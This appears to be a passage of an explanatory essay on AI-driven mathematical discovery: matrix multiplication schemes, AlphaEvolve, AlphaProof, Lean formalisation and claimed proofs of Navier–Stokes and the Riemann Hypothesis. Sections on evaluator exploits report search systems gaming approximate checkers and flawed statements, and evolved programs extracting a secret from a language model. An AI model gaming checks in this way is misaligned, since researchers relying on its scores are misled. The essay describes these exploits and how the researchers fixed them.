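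Researchers have since found many new schemes with a much simpler technique, flip-graph search. It starts from a scheme that is already correct and makes small changes that keep it correct. As *GPU-Accelerated Search for Fast Matrix Multiplication over F₂* explains, a flip takes two terms that share a factor and rewrites them:

$$A \otimes B \otimes C + A \otimes B' \otimes C' = A \otimes B \otimes (C+C') + A \otimes (B'-B) \otimes C'.$$

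Most flips leave the count unchanged. But if a series of flips happens to make $B'$ equal to $B$, the last term vanishes and the scheme has one fewer multiplication. The search uses no neural network. In *Fast Matrix Multiplication in Small Formats* (2026), a search of this kind improved the count for 79 sizes. It ran on machines including a laptop and a 20-core workstation, and the workstation typically produced one to five improvements a day.

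### The 48-multiplication result

In May 2025, *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) announced a scheme that multiplies two 4×4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications. As usual, the AlphaEvolve system evolved a search program, which then found the scheme. The scheme lowers the exponent to $\log_4 48 \approx 2.7925$ and reduces the number of multiplications for matrices of size 1,024 by about a tenth. Novikov and colleagues called it the first improvement in 56 years over Strassen's algorithm "in this setting", and much of the later argument was about what that phrase meant.

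One objection came within about a week, in *About That 4x4 Matrix Multiplication Result*, a post on a forum for users of the algebra software Maple. It points out that Shmuel Winograd's work of 1968 already gave a method with 48 multiplications, based on the identity

$$a_1b_1 + a_2b_2 = (a_1+b_2)(a_2+b_1) - a_1a_2 - b_1b_2.$$

The products $a_1a_2$ and $b_1b_2$ each involve only one of the matrices, so a program can compute them once and reuse them for a whole row or column. For 4×4 matrices this means 8 products from $A$, 8 from $B$ and 32 mixed ones, or 48 in total. In 1970 Abraham Waksman reduced the total to 46. His method therefore multiplies two 4×4 matrices of ordinary numbers with fewer multiplications than AlphaEvolve's.

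However, expanding the right-hand side produces $b_2a_2$, and the identity holds only if this equals $a_2b_2$, as it does for numbers but generally not for matrices. Winograd's and Waksman's methods therefore fail on blocks, so they can't be applied recursively in this way to improve the exponent. Among schemes that do work on blocks, 49 was the lowest previous count. The post accepts this but criticises the white paper's introduction for suggesting a broader claim.

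Earlier work also weakens AlphaEvolve's claim to be first. Moran, Schwartz and Yuan (2026), in *Complex to Rational Fast Matrix Multiplication*, credit Igor Kaporin with a 48-multiplication scheme for complex matrices that also works on blocks. Kaporin used a numerical method, nonlinear least squares, and his article appeared in November 2024, two years after AlphaTensor and six months before the AlphaEvolve announcement. Epoch AI's *The Rank of the 4×4 Matrix-Multiplication Tensor* still names AlphaEvolve's scheme as the first over the complex numbers, but going by the dates, Kaporin has the better claim.

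AlphaEvolve's scheme differs from Kaporin's, though, and turned out to be more useful. Its original coefficients include $\sqrt{-1}$, a serious handicap for real matrices because multiplying two complex numbers the usual way takes four real multiplications. Dumas, Pernet and Sedoglavic (2025), in *A non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4x4 matrices using 48 non-complex multiplications*, removed the complex numbers with a change of coordinates. Inserting an invertible matrix and its inverse between two factors leaves their product unchanged, because $AB = (AV)(V^{-1}B)$, but changes the coefficients of the scheme. The right choice of matrices made every coefficient rational. Moran and colleagues later proved that no such change makes Kaporin's scheme real. They also proved that none turns all of AlphaEvolve's coefficients into whole numbers, so its scheme still requires division by 2.

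| Method for 4×4 matrices | Multiplications | Where it works | Works on blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| School method | 64 | any arithmetic | yes |
| Winograd, 1968 | 48 | entries that commute | no |
| Strassen's scheme used twice, 1969 | 49 | any arithmetic | yes |
| Waksman, 1970 | 46 | entries that commute, with division by 2 | no |
| AlphaTensor, 2022 | 47 | modulo 2 | yes |
| Kaporin, 2024 | 48 | complex numbers | yes |
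| AlphaEvolve, 2025 | 48 | complex numbers | yes |
| Dumas and colleagues, 2025 | 48 | any arithmetic with division by 2 | yes |

Epoch AI lists finding a scheme over the complex numbers with fewer than 48 multiplications as an open problem. It thinks 48 is unlikely to be the minimum, but warns that someone might beat it with sheer computing power and learn no new mathematics.

### From counting to timing

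Mathematicians who study the exponent care about the number of multiplications itself, while programmers use it as a proxy for running time, often a poor one. The best proven upper bound on the exponent is 2.371339, far below any in the table, but Moran and colleagues note that many of the methods behind such bounds help only with astronomically large matrices.

In a second experiment, Fawzi and colleagues kept the game but added a final reward based on how fast the finished scheme ran on a particular chip, either an Nvidia V100 graphics processor or Google's TPU v2. They timed the multiplication of two 8,192-by-8,192 matrices, each cut into 16 blocks, applying the scheme once and using the chip's ordinary routines for the block products. ActuIA, an AI news site, reports that the schemes were 10 to 20 percent faster than commonly used algorithms on the same hardware.

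They also ran faster than Strassen's scheme applied twice, despite having the same theoretical complexity and needing more additions. A search that counted only multiplications would have scored the two equally, and one that also counted additions would have scored the slower scheme higher. The extra additions took little time because the compiler could merge many of them into single operations. That advantage depended on the machine, and schemes tuned for one chip did worse on the other. Measured time is closer to what a programmer wants, but only for the hardware and software used in the test.

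According to the Maple post, AlphaEvolve's scheme has 1,264 additions before any simplification, compared with 318 for the two-level Strassen scheme. Dumas and colleagues arranged their rational version so that it needs 315 operations besides the 48 multiplications. Applied recursively, it takes about $10.84\,N^{2.7925}$ operations in total, while Strassen's original scheme, with its 18 additions, takes about $7\,N^{2.8074}$. The rational version therefore needs fewer operations only when the matrices have more than about 6 trillion rows. This threshold is very sensitive to the constants. Dumas and colleagues think they may get 10.84 down to 8.19, which would lower the threshold to about 38,000 rows, though versions of Strassen's scheme that need fewer operations would raise it again.

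Researchers now also use search to reduce the number of additions. For 3×3 matrices, the best known count has been 23 multiplications since 1976, and papers cited in *So Many Ways to Multiply 3×3 Matrices* (2026) reduce the additions from 60 to 52 while keeping the 23 multiplications.

Even a full count of operations leaves out the time a processor spends waiting for data. Fast schemes create many intermediate blocks, which the computer has to store and fetch, while the school method reads memory in an orderly way. According to the Maple post, that usually makes the school method the fastest in practice, and Maple generally uses it.

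Schemes with fewer multiplications can also lose accuracy to rounding. Suppose a computer keeps eight significant digits, and take $a_{11} = 1$, $a_{12} = 0$, $b_{12} = 1$ and $b_{22} = 10^{10}$. The school method correctly gives $c_{12} = 1 \times 1 + 0 \times 10^{10} = 1$. Strassen's scheme first computes $p_3 = 1 - 10^{10}$, which rounds to $-10^{10}$, and then adds $p_5 = 10^{10}$, so it gives 0. Strassen's formula is correct when nothing is rounded, which the check in AlphaTensor's game also assumes. Schemes with the same number of multiplications differ in how much rounding error they build up. In *A more accurate rational non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4x4 matrices* (2026), Dumas, Pernet and Sedoglavic changed the coordinates of the 48-multiplication scheme once more, this time to reduce the rounding error.

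## Open mathematical problems, where the checker is approximate

AlphaTensor's schemes use small whole numbers, so a computer can check them without rounding. Many open problems in mathematics concern distances, areas or integrals, which a computer usually approximates by rounding numbers and sampling curves and movements at a limited number of points. A search can score well by finding places where the approximation is wrong.

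Georgiev and colleagues ran into this repeatedly when they tried AlphaEvolve on 67 mathematical problems. They reported their failures as well as their successes, including problems they had attempted only briefly.

### From FunSearch to AlphaEvolve

DeepMind's FunSearch (2023) set the pattern for these systems. It found new solutions to the cap set problem, among other results. The points in this problem have $n$ coordinates, each 0, 1 or 2, and addition wraps around so that $2+1=0$. Three different points lie on a line exactly when they add up to zero in every coordinate, and a cap set is a set of points with no three on a line. For $n=2$, the points (0,0), (0,1), (1,0) and (1,1) form a cap set, because the four ways of choosing three of them give the sums (1,1), (1,2), (2,1) and (2,2), none of which is (0,0). The problem is to find the largest cap set for each $n$. For $n=8$ there are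 6,561 points and far too many sets of points to try them all, so FunSearch evolved a short function that builds the set. Its evaluator was exact because checking a cap set takes only whole-number arithmetic.

AlphaEvolve reuses FunSearch's basic loop, in which a language model rewrites some of the better-scoring programs in a population. The model's changes usually leave a program that runs, whereas random changes to the text would nearly always break it. The model can also draw on the logic of earlier programs and on advice that a person has put in the prompt. Many of its ideas are wrong, but they do little harm because the evaluator gives them low scores and they drop out of the population.

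FunSearch needed millions of samples from small language models and gained nothing from larger ones. AlphaEvolve needs only thousands, does better with stronger models, and gives them much more context. Its evaluator can also run for hours on many processors, while FunSearch's had to finish within 20 minutes on a single processor.

Cheap models are still useful. On one fairly easy problem, Georgiev and colleagues found that a cheap model needed about twice as many calls as an expensive one. But the expensive model cost roughly 15 times as much per unit of input text and 30 times as much per unit of output, so the cheap one could beat the published record for a few dollars. On a harder problem, the cheap model never found the most elaborate constructions. Runs that used only expensive models sometimes did worse than runs that occasionally used cheap ones too, perhaps because the cheap models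 added variety.

AlphaEvolve's users also decide whether an evolved program should write down an object directly or search for one, as in most of these experiments. Programs that search broadly tend to do best early on, and programs that make fine adjustments do best later. Each of these programs starts from the best object so far, so several programs in sequence may have produced the final object, and reading any one of them may not explain it.

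The third option is a general formula. The program receives a size $n$ and must produce a solution, and its score is an average over many sizes. One test was the sixth problem of the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, which asks for the fewest rectangular tiles that can cover an $n \times n$ grid so that every row and column has exactly one bare square, with $n=2025$. An easy arrangement takes $2n-2$ tiles, or 4,048. When $n$ is a perfect square, as 2025 is, the fewest possible is $n+2\sqrt n-3$, or 2,112. AlphaEvolve found programs that reach this minimum for every perfect square, but it couldn't prove that fewer tiles are impossible. The prompt asked for a construction that works for all $n$, but the score covered only perfect squares, and the programs' results were erratic for other values of $n$.

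### What AlphaEvolve found and missed

In the paper that introduced AlphaEvolve and the 48-multiplication scheme, Novikov and colleagues tried the system on more than 50 open mathematical problems, and it improved the best known result on about a fifth of them. In the larger study, AlphaEvolve matched the best known result on most of the 67 problems and improved on it for several.

| Problem | Best before | AlphaEvolve |
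|---|---|---|
| Most spheres that can touch a central one of the same size, in 11 dimensions | 592 | 593 |
| Most points in a 64 × 64 grid with no three forming an isosceles triangle, flat ones included | 110 | 112 |
| Smallest value of $b^2/n$, where $b$ whole numbers have every number from 1 to $n$ among their differences | 2.6571 | 2.6390 |
| Largest area of a flat "sofa" that fits around a corner in a corridor of width 1 | 2.2195, proven optimal | within 0.02% |
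| Points in a square, with the smallest triangle they form as large as possible | records for various numbers of points | none beaten |

The third row shows that a record can be simple. Its old value came from 128 integers whose differences include every integer from 1 to 6,166, which gives $128^2/6166 = 2.6571$.

AlphaEvolve did not disprove any major open conjecture. It did not find a polygon that would answer a question by Erdős about equal distances (discussed below), or a counterexample to a conjecture by Duchi about products of matrices. These failures are weak evidence for the conjectures, because a search can miss a counterexample that exists. AlphaEvolve also struggled with problems about prime numbers, even with expert hints.

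Hints made a large difference on other problems. Without advice, AlphaEvolve did not beat 2.6571 in the third row. It reached 2.6390 only after the researchers gave it code for Singer difference sets, a classical construction. For the grid, they told it that the best arrangement was probably close to symmetric, with most of its points near the edge. Within a few days, it found an arrangement of 112 points, which earlier researchers had guessed was possible and had spent months looking for.

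The most striking hint gave AlphaEvolve only the size of a known solution, with no method for finding one. A Nikodym set is a set of points such that every point of the space lies on a line whose other points all belong to the set. In a plane with $q^2$ points, where $q$ is the square of a prime, mathematicians already knew sets as small as about $q^2-q^{3/2}$ points. AlphaEvolve's first sets left out only some multiple of $q\log q$ points, far fewer than $q^{3/2}$ when $q$ is large. When the researchers added to the prompt that about $q^2-q^{3/2}$ was possible, it immediately found sets that left out some multiple of $q^{3/2}$ points, and it eventually matched the known size. Nobody can give that hint with certainty on an open problem, so tests on solved problems may make the system look more capable than it is on unsolved ones.

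### From a pattern to a checked proof

A search over particular sizes can't show that a pattern continues for ever. For finite-field Kakeya sets, Georgiev and colleagues combined AlphaEvolve with two other Google systems to get from examples to a proof. They worked with points whose coordinates are whole numbers modulo a prime $p$. A Kakeya set contains a full line in every direction, and the aim is to make it as small as possible. They went through four steps:

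1. AlphaEvolve looked for programs that build small Kakeya sets for any $p$, and the evaluator scored each program on many large primes.
2. Deep Think, a reasoning system, took a promising program and derived a formula for the size of its sets, with a proof in ordinary mathematical language.
3. The researchers compared the formula with the actual sizes for several primes.
4. In one case AlphaProof translated the proof into Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step.

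In three dimensions, one of the constructions has

$$\tfrac14p^3+\tfrac78p^2-\tfrac18$$

points, for every prime that leaves remainder 1 when divided by 4. For $p=5$ this is 53 of the 125 points in the space, and those 53 contain a line in each of the 31 directions. The best earlier result had the same first two terms and an unspecified remainder of the order of $p$, so the improvement is slight.

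The last step worked only because the proof, though long, was elementary. In four dimensions, Deep Think's proof involved elliptic curves and was too hard for AlphaProof. There was no exact formula to compare with the computed sizes either, so the mathematicians checked the proof by hand. They also found that the construction was close to one that Bukh and Chao had already published. They had not given AlphaEvolve that paper, but the work may have been in its language model's training data.

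AlphaEvolve's construction for Nikodym sets in three dimensions was too complicated for Deep Think to analyse easily. The mathematicians simplified it, added random choices and obtained a better result than AlphaEvolve or the earlier literature had, and they wrote the proof themselves.

### One record in numbers

The first autocorrelation inequality makes it possible to follow one record through several systems. Take a function $f$ that is never negative and is zero outside the interval from $-\tfrac14$ to $\tfrac14$. The inequality states that

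$$\max_t \int f(t-x)\,f(x)\,dx \;\ge\; C\left(\int f(x)\,dx\right)^2,$$

and the problem is to find the largest $C$ for which this holds for every such $f$. The integral on the left measures how much $f$ overlaps with a reversed and shifted copy of itself. So $C$ describes how much overlap there must be at some shift, however cleverly one spreads $f$ out. The question comes from the study of Sidon sets, sets of whole numbers in which no two pairs have the same sum.

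Divide the left side by the squared integral on the right and call the ratio $R(f)$. Since $C$ has to work for every function, it can't exceed $R(f)$ for any of them, and each function therefore gives an upper bound. For a function made of $n$ steps of equal width with heights $h_1,\dots,h_n$, the ratio is

$$R=\frac{2n\,\max_k\sum_{i+j=k}h_ih_j}{(h_1+\dots+h_n)^2}.$$

A flat function gives $R=2$. Two steps with heights 2 and 1 do better. The sums in the numerator are $2\times2=4$, $2\times1+1\times2=4$ and $1\times1=1$. The largest is 4, so $R=4\times4/9\approx1.78$. If the heights are whole numbers, a computer can check the result without rounding until the final division.

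Mathematicians once conjectured that a particular smooth curve, with $R=\pi/2\approx1.5708$, was the best possible, but a function with only ten steps can beat it. AlphaEvolve improved the record after the researchers told it about an optimisation method from the earlier literature.

| Source of the function | Upper bound on $C$ |
|---|---|
| Best before AlphaEvolve | 1.50992 |
| AlphaEvolve | 1.5032 |
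| TTT-Discover, which also trains its language model during the search | 1.50287 |
| CORAL, which lets long-running AI agents direct the search | 1.50282 |
| AgentDiscover | 1.50274 |

The last three rows come from Farahbakhsh and colleagues, whose AgentDiscover function ranked first on a public leaderboard on 3 October 2026. They ran AgentDiscover and CORAL once each on this problem, with web search switched on, so either system could look up earlier work. The results are still valid bounds, since a function's ratio doesn't depend on where the idea came from, but they are poor evidence about which system searches better.

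AlphaEvolve accounts for about 94 percent of the total drop from 1.50992 to 1.50274. The best proven lower bound that Georgiev and colleagues list is 1.28, so these systems together closed about 3 percent of the gap between that bound and the best human construction.

Searching over functions can lower the upper bound on $C$ but cannot raise the lower bound. One function with a ratio of 1.50274 shows that $C$ is no larger than that. To show that $C$ is at least 1.28, someone has to prove that no function has a ratio below 1.28, and testing millions of functions leaves infinitely many untested. Computers can help with such proofs, but they would have to search for something other than a good $f$. A long series of failed attempts to beat a record also doesn't show that the record is final. After AlphaEvolve's result, Damek Davis made a very thorough attempt with other optimisation methods and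 found nothing better, but later systems did.

### Exploits in approximate checkers

The ratio is easy to calculate exactly for step functions. The researchers learned the value of this on the first problem they tried, which was related to the one above. They let AlphaEvolve propose any function, and their program estimated the integrals numerically. Every time, AlphaEvolve eventually proposed a highly irregular function for which the estimates were badly wrong, and it received an impossibly high score.

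Another exploit involved a curve, already known exactly, that gives the smallest share of triangles a large network can contain at each density of links. AlphaEvolve had to approximate the curve with 100 example networks, each of which gives one point on or above it. The evaluator joined the points with straight lines, and AlphaEvolve had to minimize the area under them. But parts of the true curve bulge upwards, so a straight line between two points on such a part passes below the curve. AlphaEvolve placed its points where the lines cut off the most area, and its total came out smaller than the area under the true curve.

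The researchers noticed because they knew the right answer. On an open problem, researchers often have no such check. In the autocorrelation problem, a theorem rules out any bound below 1.28, but none rules out 1.49, so an error that moved a score from 1.51 to 1.49 could go unnoticed.

AlphaEvolve found a cruder exploit in a problem of Erdős, who asked whether every convex polygon has a vertex with no four other vertices at the same distance from it. A counterexample is a convex polygon in which every vertex has four others equally far from it. The first evaluator accepted distances as equal if they agreed to high numerical precision, and AlphaEvolve placed many of the points almost on top of each other. For example, if the evaluator ignores differences below $10^{-9}$, a polygon can pass with twelve vertices in three tight clusters of four, each less than $10^{-9}$ across. From any vertex,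 the distances to the four points of another cluster differ by less than the tolerance. This polygon is nearly a triangle, and it doesn't answer Erdős's question because those distances need not be exactly equal.

A tighter tolerance would only have led to tighter clusters. The researchers instead fixed the polygon's overall size and divided the error in the distances by the square of its shortest side. Shrinking that side to a tenth of its length makes the penalty for the same error a hundred times larger. With this score, AlphaEvolve found polygons in which every vertex has three others at equal distance from it, which mathematicians already knew to exist, but none in which every vertex has four.

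For the moving sofa problem, AlphaEvolve proposes a path through the corridor as a sequence of shifts and turns. The evaluator starts with a shape that fills the corridor and cuts away everything that hits a wall along the path. If it checks only the listed positions, part of the sofa can pass through the inner corner between them, so a path with large jumps allows an impossibly large sofa. The researchers broke the path into very small movements and counted only the parts of the sofa that they could prove stayed inside the corridor throughout. A margin is one way to prove this. If no point moves more than 0.001 between two checks, a point at least 0.001 from every wall at the first check can't pass through a wall before the second.

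This worst-case scoring resolves any uncertainty against the candidate, so errors can lower a score but can't raise it above the true value. The same idea repaired the evaluator for the triangle problem. The true curve never falls and its slope never exceeds 3, so from each point the evaluator drew a level line to the left and a line of slope 3 to the right. Together, these lines can't pass below the curve. AlphaEvolve then converged to the correct solution.

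Scoring candidates only by what can be guaranteed gives good ones less credit than they deserve. In a three-dimensional version of the sofa problem, AlphaEvolve found a shape whose volume the researchers estimated at about 1.84, but they could guarantee only 1.81. That still exceeded their estimates of 1.74 and 1.77 for the two earlier candidates, but the same gap between estimate and guarantee could have hidden a smaller improvement.

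Interval arithmetic applies worst-case scoring to rounding. The computer replaces each number with a range certain to contain it, such as 1.4142 to 1.4143 for $\sqrt2$, and accepts a claim only if it holds throughout the range. This can prove that one distance is larger than another, but overlapping ranges can't prove that two distances are equal. Proving equality requires exact arithmetic, which may force people to narrow the search. In one search that counted how often given points lie on given lines, researchers allowed only points with whole-number coordinates and lines with rational slopes and intercepts. This made every check exact, but the search could never find arrangements that can't be drawn with such points and lines.

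A theorem can sometimes turn an approximate answer into a proof that an exact one exists. For the 593 touching spheres, the evaluator added up the overlaps, and AlphaEvolve got the total below about $10^{-20}$. With a total that small, fairly simple mathematics proves that an exact arrangement exists nearby. AlphaEvolve also took two hours to find seven cylinders that all touch one another to within a similar error. An earlier team had used about four months of computing time on one such arrangement, but their result included a proof that the exact arrangement exists, and AlphaEvolve's does not.

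A language model used in the evaluation can be exploited in a different way. In a side experiment, evolved programs had to identify a hidden mathematical function and could question a cheap language model that knew the function but had been told not to reveal it. The best programs came to rely on phrasings that made the model reveal the function. The researchers then limited the model to yes-or-no answers, which helped, but it still often got the harder questions wrong.

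### How much credit evolution deserves

A record found by an evolutionary system doesn't show that evolutionary search was necessary. The language model might have done as well with a simpler procedure, or with many independent attempts at the same prompt.

*Automated Discovery Has No Universally Superior Harness* (Gupta, Lei and colleagues, 2026) compared 30 search strategies on three mathematical problems, including circle packing, using four language models with 3 to 120 billion parameters. For each combination of model and problem, every strategy got the same number of attempts. The baseline repeatedly asked the model to modify the best program so far, without keeping a varied population of programs.

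No strategy was reliably better than this baseline. The most successful one modified a randomly chosen earlier program 20 percent of the time and the best program so far the rest of the time. It looked significantly better when tested alone ($p=0.023$), but among 30 strategies one may well look good by luck, and correcting for this raised the p-value to 0.68. The full method of OpenEvolve, the open-source version of AlphaEvolve, came last. It did help to start several strategies, drop those that were behind partway through and give the remaining budget to the others. The best such schedule raised the average score from 84.35 to 85.75 percent.

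The baseline still builds on its best result, so it is a simple form of evolution. The comparison is therefore evidence against elaborate populations and selection rules, at least with these models, but it does not show whether building on earlier programs helps. Gupta and colleagues did not test AlphaEvolve itself.

Comparisons between systems are often too small to trust. In *Evolution or Illusion?*, Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026) ran three evolutionary strategies 40 times each on five tasks, with 200 rounds per run. On the problem of placing points so that the smallest triangle they form is as large as possible, AdaEvolve had the best average score for a single run, but EvoX had the best score when each strategy could keep the best of its 40 runs. A study with one run per system would probably have picked the wrong strategy for anyone able to do 40 runs. The extra runs also exposed a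 flaw in one task's evaluator. On a task about scheduling database transactions, AdaEvolve's best score was about four times the best earlier result, but it came from a program that scheduled one transaction out of every 100 and ignored the rest. Only two of the 40 runs found this exploit, so a single run would have had a one in twenty chance of revealing the flaw.

A follow-up paper, *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens* (Oved, Pony and colleagues, 2026), compared the same strategies with independent attempts that never see an earlier program. Researchers usually give both sides the same number of attempts. But evolutionary prompts include earlier programs, so each evolutionary attempt used 16,000 to 39,000 tokens (the small pieces of text that language models process), compared with 4,000 to 6,000 for an independent one. Oved and colleagues gave both sides the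 same number of tokens and removed the exploits they found. Evolution's advantage was then 5 percent or less in 12 of 15 combinations of task and strategy, including one where it was slightly behind. In the other three, all on the triangle problem, it led by 23 to 28 percent. Oved and colleagues think that problem rewards a long series of small improvements, while on the other tasks a fresh attempt is almost as good. They also call their margins lower bounds, because the evolutionary runs were still improving when the comparison stopped.

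But an advantage of a few percent can decide who holds a record. On circle packing, two of the three strategies beat independent attempts by 4 percent at equal cost, or about 0.1 in the sum of the radii. That is about fifty times the margin by which AlphaEvolve beat the best human packing. The autocorrelation bound is now less than half a percent better than it was before AlphaEvolve.

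## Formal proofs, where the error moves into the statement

AlphaEvolve's exploits in open mathematical problems depended on rounding, or on what happened between the points that an evaluator checked. A formal proof prevents both, because a computer checks every step and one proof can cover infinitely many cases. In a search for formal proofs, the evaluator therefore rejects every wrong proof, as long as the checking program has no bugs. But it checks a proof only against the statement that someone typed in, which may differ from the one mathematicians wanted to prove.

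### What Lean checks

Most of this work uses the programming language Lean. A Lean file contains definitions, a statement and a proof. A program called the kernel accepts a step of the proof only if it follows from the axioms, the definitions or something already proved. As Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* explains, people still have to make sure that the Lean statement is logically equivalent to what they set out to prove.

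The twin prime conjecture, for example, is the famously hard conjecture that for every number $n$ there is a prime $p$ larger than $n$ for which $p+2$ is also prime. If someone states it in Lean but forgets the condition "larger than $n$", then $p=3$ works for every $n$, because 3 and 5 are both prime, and Lean correctly accepts a very short proof. A forgotten condition can also make a claim false. Goldbach's conjecture is that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. Without "greater than 2", the number 2 is a counterexample.

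Other flaws are harder to spot. If two conditions in a statement contradict each other, the statement is true whatever its conclusion, because nothing meets both conditions. Lean also has conventions that mathematicians don't use on paper. For example, it defines $1/0$ as 0 so that division always returns a number, which makes "some number $x$ has $1/x=0$" a theorem. A system searching for any proof that Lean accepts will use such flaws whenever they make the proof easier.

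### How AlphaProof finds proofs

Google DeepMind's AlphaProof applies the approach of AlphaZero, the self-taught chess and Go program, to proofs in Lean. Hubert, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Olympiad-Level Formal Mathematical Reasoning with Reinforcement Learning*, described the method in the journal *Nature*. It has three stages:

1. A language model translates problems from ordinary language into Lean statements.
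2. AlphaProof searches for proofs of these statements, and reinforcement learning makes the kinds of steps that led to complete proofs more likely in future.
3. When a new problem is too hard, AlphaProof generates many variants of it, trains on them, and tries the original again.

A proof search resembles a game for one player. The position is the list of claims that remain to be proved, and a move is a line of proof. Lean runs the line and either rejects it or returns the new list. The player wins when the list is empty. To prove that $n^2+n$ is even for every whole number $n$, one useful move splits the claim into two, one for even $n$ and one for odd $n$. $n^2$ and $n$ are both even when $n$ is even and both odd when $n$ is odd, so their sum is even in either case. The player has to prove both parts, so a split that makes one part easy is useless if it makes the other impossible.

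AlphaProof needed far more statements to practise on than people had written in Lean. According to DAIR.AI's summary of *Olympiad-Level Formal Mathematical Reasoning with Reinforcement Learning*, a translator turned about 1 million problems into about 80 million Lean statements, with a success rate of 60 percent for a single attempt. Mistranslations do little harm in training, because Lean checks each proof against the statement as written, and proving the wrong statement is still good practice. The same mistake in a problem that someone wants solved would make the answer useless.

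The third stage adapts the system to a single problem by training it on variants of that problem. Particle.news' *Nature Publishes AlphaProof, DeepMind's Verifiable Math AI Behind IMO Silver-Level Score* calls this test-time reinforcement learning. If the problem is a claim about all whole numbers, a variant might cover only the even ones or state a weaker bound. By proving the easier variants, the network learns steps that may also work on the original.

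AlphaProof's best-known result was at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for secondary school students. It solved three of the six problems, including the hardest, and a separate system, AlphaGeometry 2, solved a fourth. Together they scored as much as a silver medallist, the first time an AI system had reached medal level. Science Media Centre Spain's *An AI system could win a medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad* (2025) reports that this took several days of computation, whereas human contestants get two sessions of four and a half hours. Nature Asia (2025) adds that Hubert and colleagues acknowledged AlphaProof's limits on other kinds of difficult problems.

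### Erdős problem 124

Olympiad organisers check their problems carefully before the contest and already know the answers, but open problems get less scrutiny. In November 2025, Aristotle, a system made by the company Harmonic, produced a Lean proof for problem 124 on a website that collects Paul Erdős's questions.

The problem starts from a few whole numbers, all at least 3, called bases. List the powers of every base. The question is whether every sufficiently large number is a sum of different entries in the list, provided that the bases $d_1, d_2, \dots$ satisfy

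$$\sum_i \frac{1}{d_i-1} \ge 1.$$

The bases 3, 4 and 7 just meet this condition, because $\tfrac12+\tfrac13+\tfrac16=1$.

Much depends on whether the list includes the number 1, which is the zeroth power of every base. If it does, the answer follows quickly from a known result called Brown's criterion. Sort the list in increasing order. If it starts with 1, and no entry is larger than 1 plus the sum of all the entries before it, then every positive whole number is a sum of different entries. To check this for the powers, let $x$ be the next entry, and let $d_i^{e_i}$ be the smallest power of $d_i$ that has not come up yet, so that $d_i^{e_i} \ge x$. The earlier powers of all the bases then add up to

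$$\sum_i \frac{d_i^{e_i}-1}{d_i-1} \;\ge\; (x-1)\sum_i \frac{1}{d_i-1} \;\ge\; x-1,$$

so $x$ is at most 1 plus that sum, as the criterion requires.

Without the 1s this argument fails from the start. With bases 3, 4 and 7, it is impossible to make 1, 2, 5 or 6, and the hard question is whether such gaps ever stop. Erdős posed the problem in three papers, but in two of them he left out a condition that excluded the easy version. Aristotle proved the easy version within hours. Mindplex's *Harmonic's AI Aristotle claims solution to historic math puzzle* quotes the mathematician Terence Tao as noting that until then nobody had realised this version was easy.

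Boris Alexeev, the Harmonic mathematician who ran Aristotle, said he believed that the Lean statement faithfully expressed a slightly stronger form of the conjecture on the website. If so, the condition was already missing from the source and wasn't lost in the translation into Lean. In Nguyễn (2025), *Erdos 124 AI Solution*, a discussion among Lean users, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard replied within 41 minutes that someone who knew the problem should first confirm the statement. He also suspected a fault in the formal version that DeepMind had published.

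### The Navier–Stokes claim

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. Mathematicians had long wanted to know whether a flow that starts smoothly can reach infinite speed in a finite time. The Clay Mathematics Institute made this one of its seven Millennium Prize Problems and offered $1 million for each.

Charles Fefferman of Princeton wrote the official description of the problem. It contains four statements, and a proof of any one of them would resolve the problem. In statements A and B, the flow always remains smooth when no outside force acts on it. In C and D, it can break down under some smooth outside force. A and C concern a fluid that fills all of space, while B and D concern one whose motion repeats periodically in space. A fluid that breaks down only under a smooth outside force would therefore prove C without disproving A.

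OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), published on 8 September, announced a proof of C and D. In the proof, the fluid starts at rest, and a smooth force drives it into a vortex that shrinks and speeds up without limit. OpenAI had given different groups of AI agents different versions of the problem. About 100 agents first spent roughly 50 hours on a related question about fluids without viscosity. OpenAI passed their solution to the agents working on Navier–Stokes, and a group of about 10,000 found the proof 88 hours after the first agents started. The model GPT-6 Astra then took 17 hours to write and check the Lean version. Quanta reported that Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI put the computing cost at several million dollars.

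Faisal (2026), in *AI Helped Claim the 'Real' Navier-Stokes Proof*, reports that many mathematicians regard the version without a force as the real problem. But Fefferman, whose opinion should count for a good deal here, told Quanta that he was "thrilled that the problem was solved". The official wording clearly permits a force but requires it to be smooth, which is a serious restriction. Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, whose strategy OpenAI's proof builds on, had already constructed breakdowns with rougher forces, so a Lean statement that omitted the smoothness requirement would have been much easier to prove.

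On 20 November, Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic claimed a breakdown without any outside force. The same day, Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, which he had found with Anthropic's model Claude. Their outside confirmation differs a great deal:

| Claim | Formal check | Outside confirmation |
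|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Navier–Stokes with a smooth force | Lean proof with public code | no independent verification reported at the announcement |
| Buckmaster and Alpöge, Navier–Stokes without a force | incomplete in public, because the team has not released a numerical certificate that the proof needs | none reported in November |
| Alpöge, Riemann Hypothesis | Lean proof of 17 million lines | two Lean organisations certified the statement and the proof |

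For the first row, International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Says AI Agents Solved $1M Navier-Stokes Math Problem In 88 Hours* also noted that the Clay Institute had not accepted the result. OpenAI does not intend to claim the prize.

Checking the Riemann proof took about a day. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic's Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes how the Lean Focused Research Organization and the Mathlib Initiative ran the proof through several independent checkers, two of which have been formally proven never to accept an incorrect proof. The organisations checked an inert export of the proof to guard against malicious code in the original files. The code depends directly only on Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, so the statement was presumably much easier to review than the proof. Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may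 solve their hardest problems* states that nobody outside the two teams had confirmed either November statement. The joint certificate contradicts this for the Riemann Hypothesis, since it covers "both the statement and the proof". Alpöge admits that he does not yet fully understand the argument.

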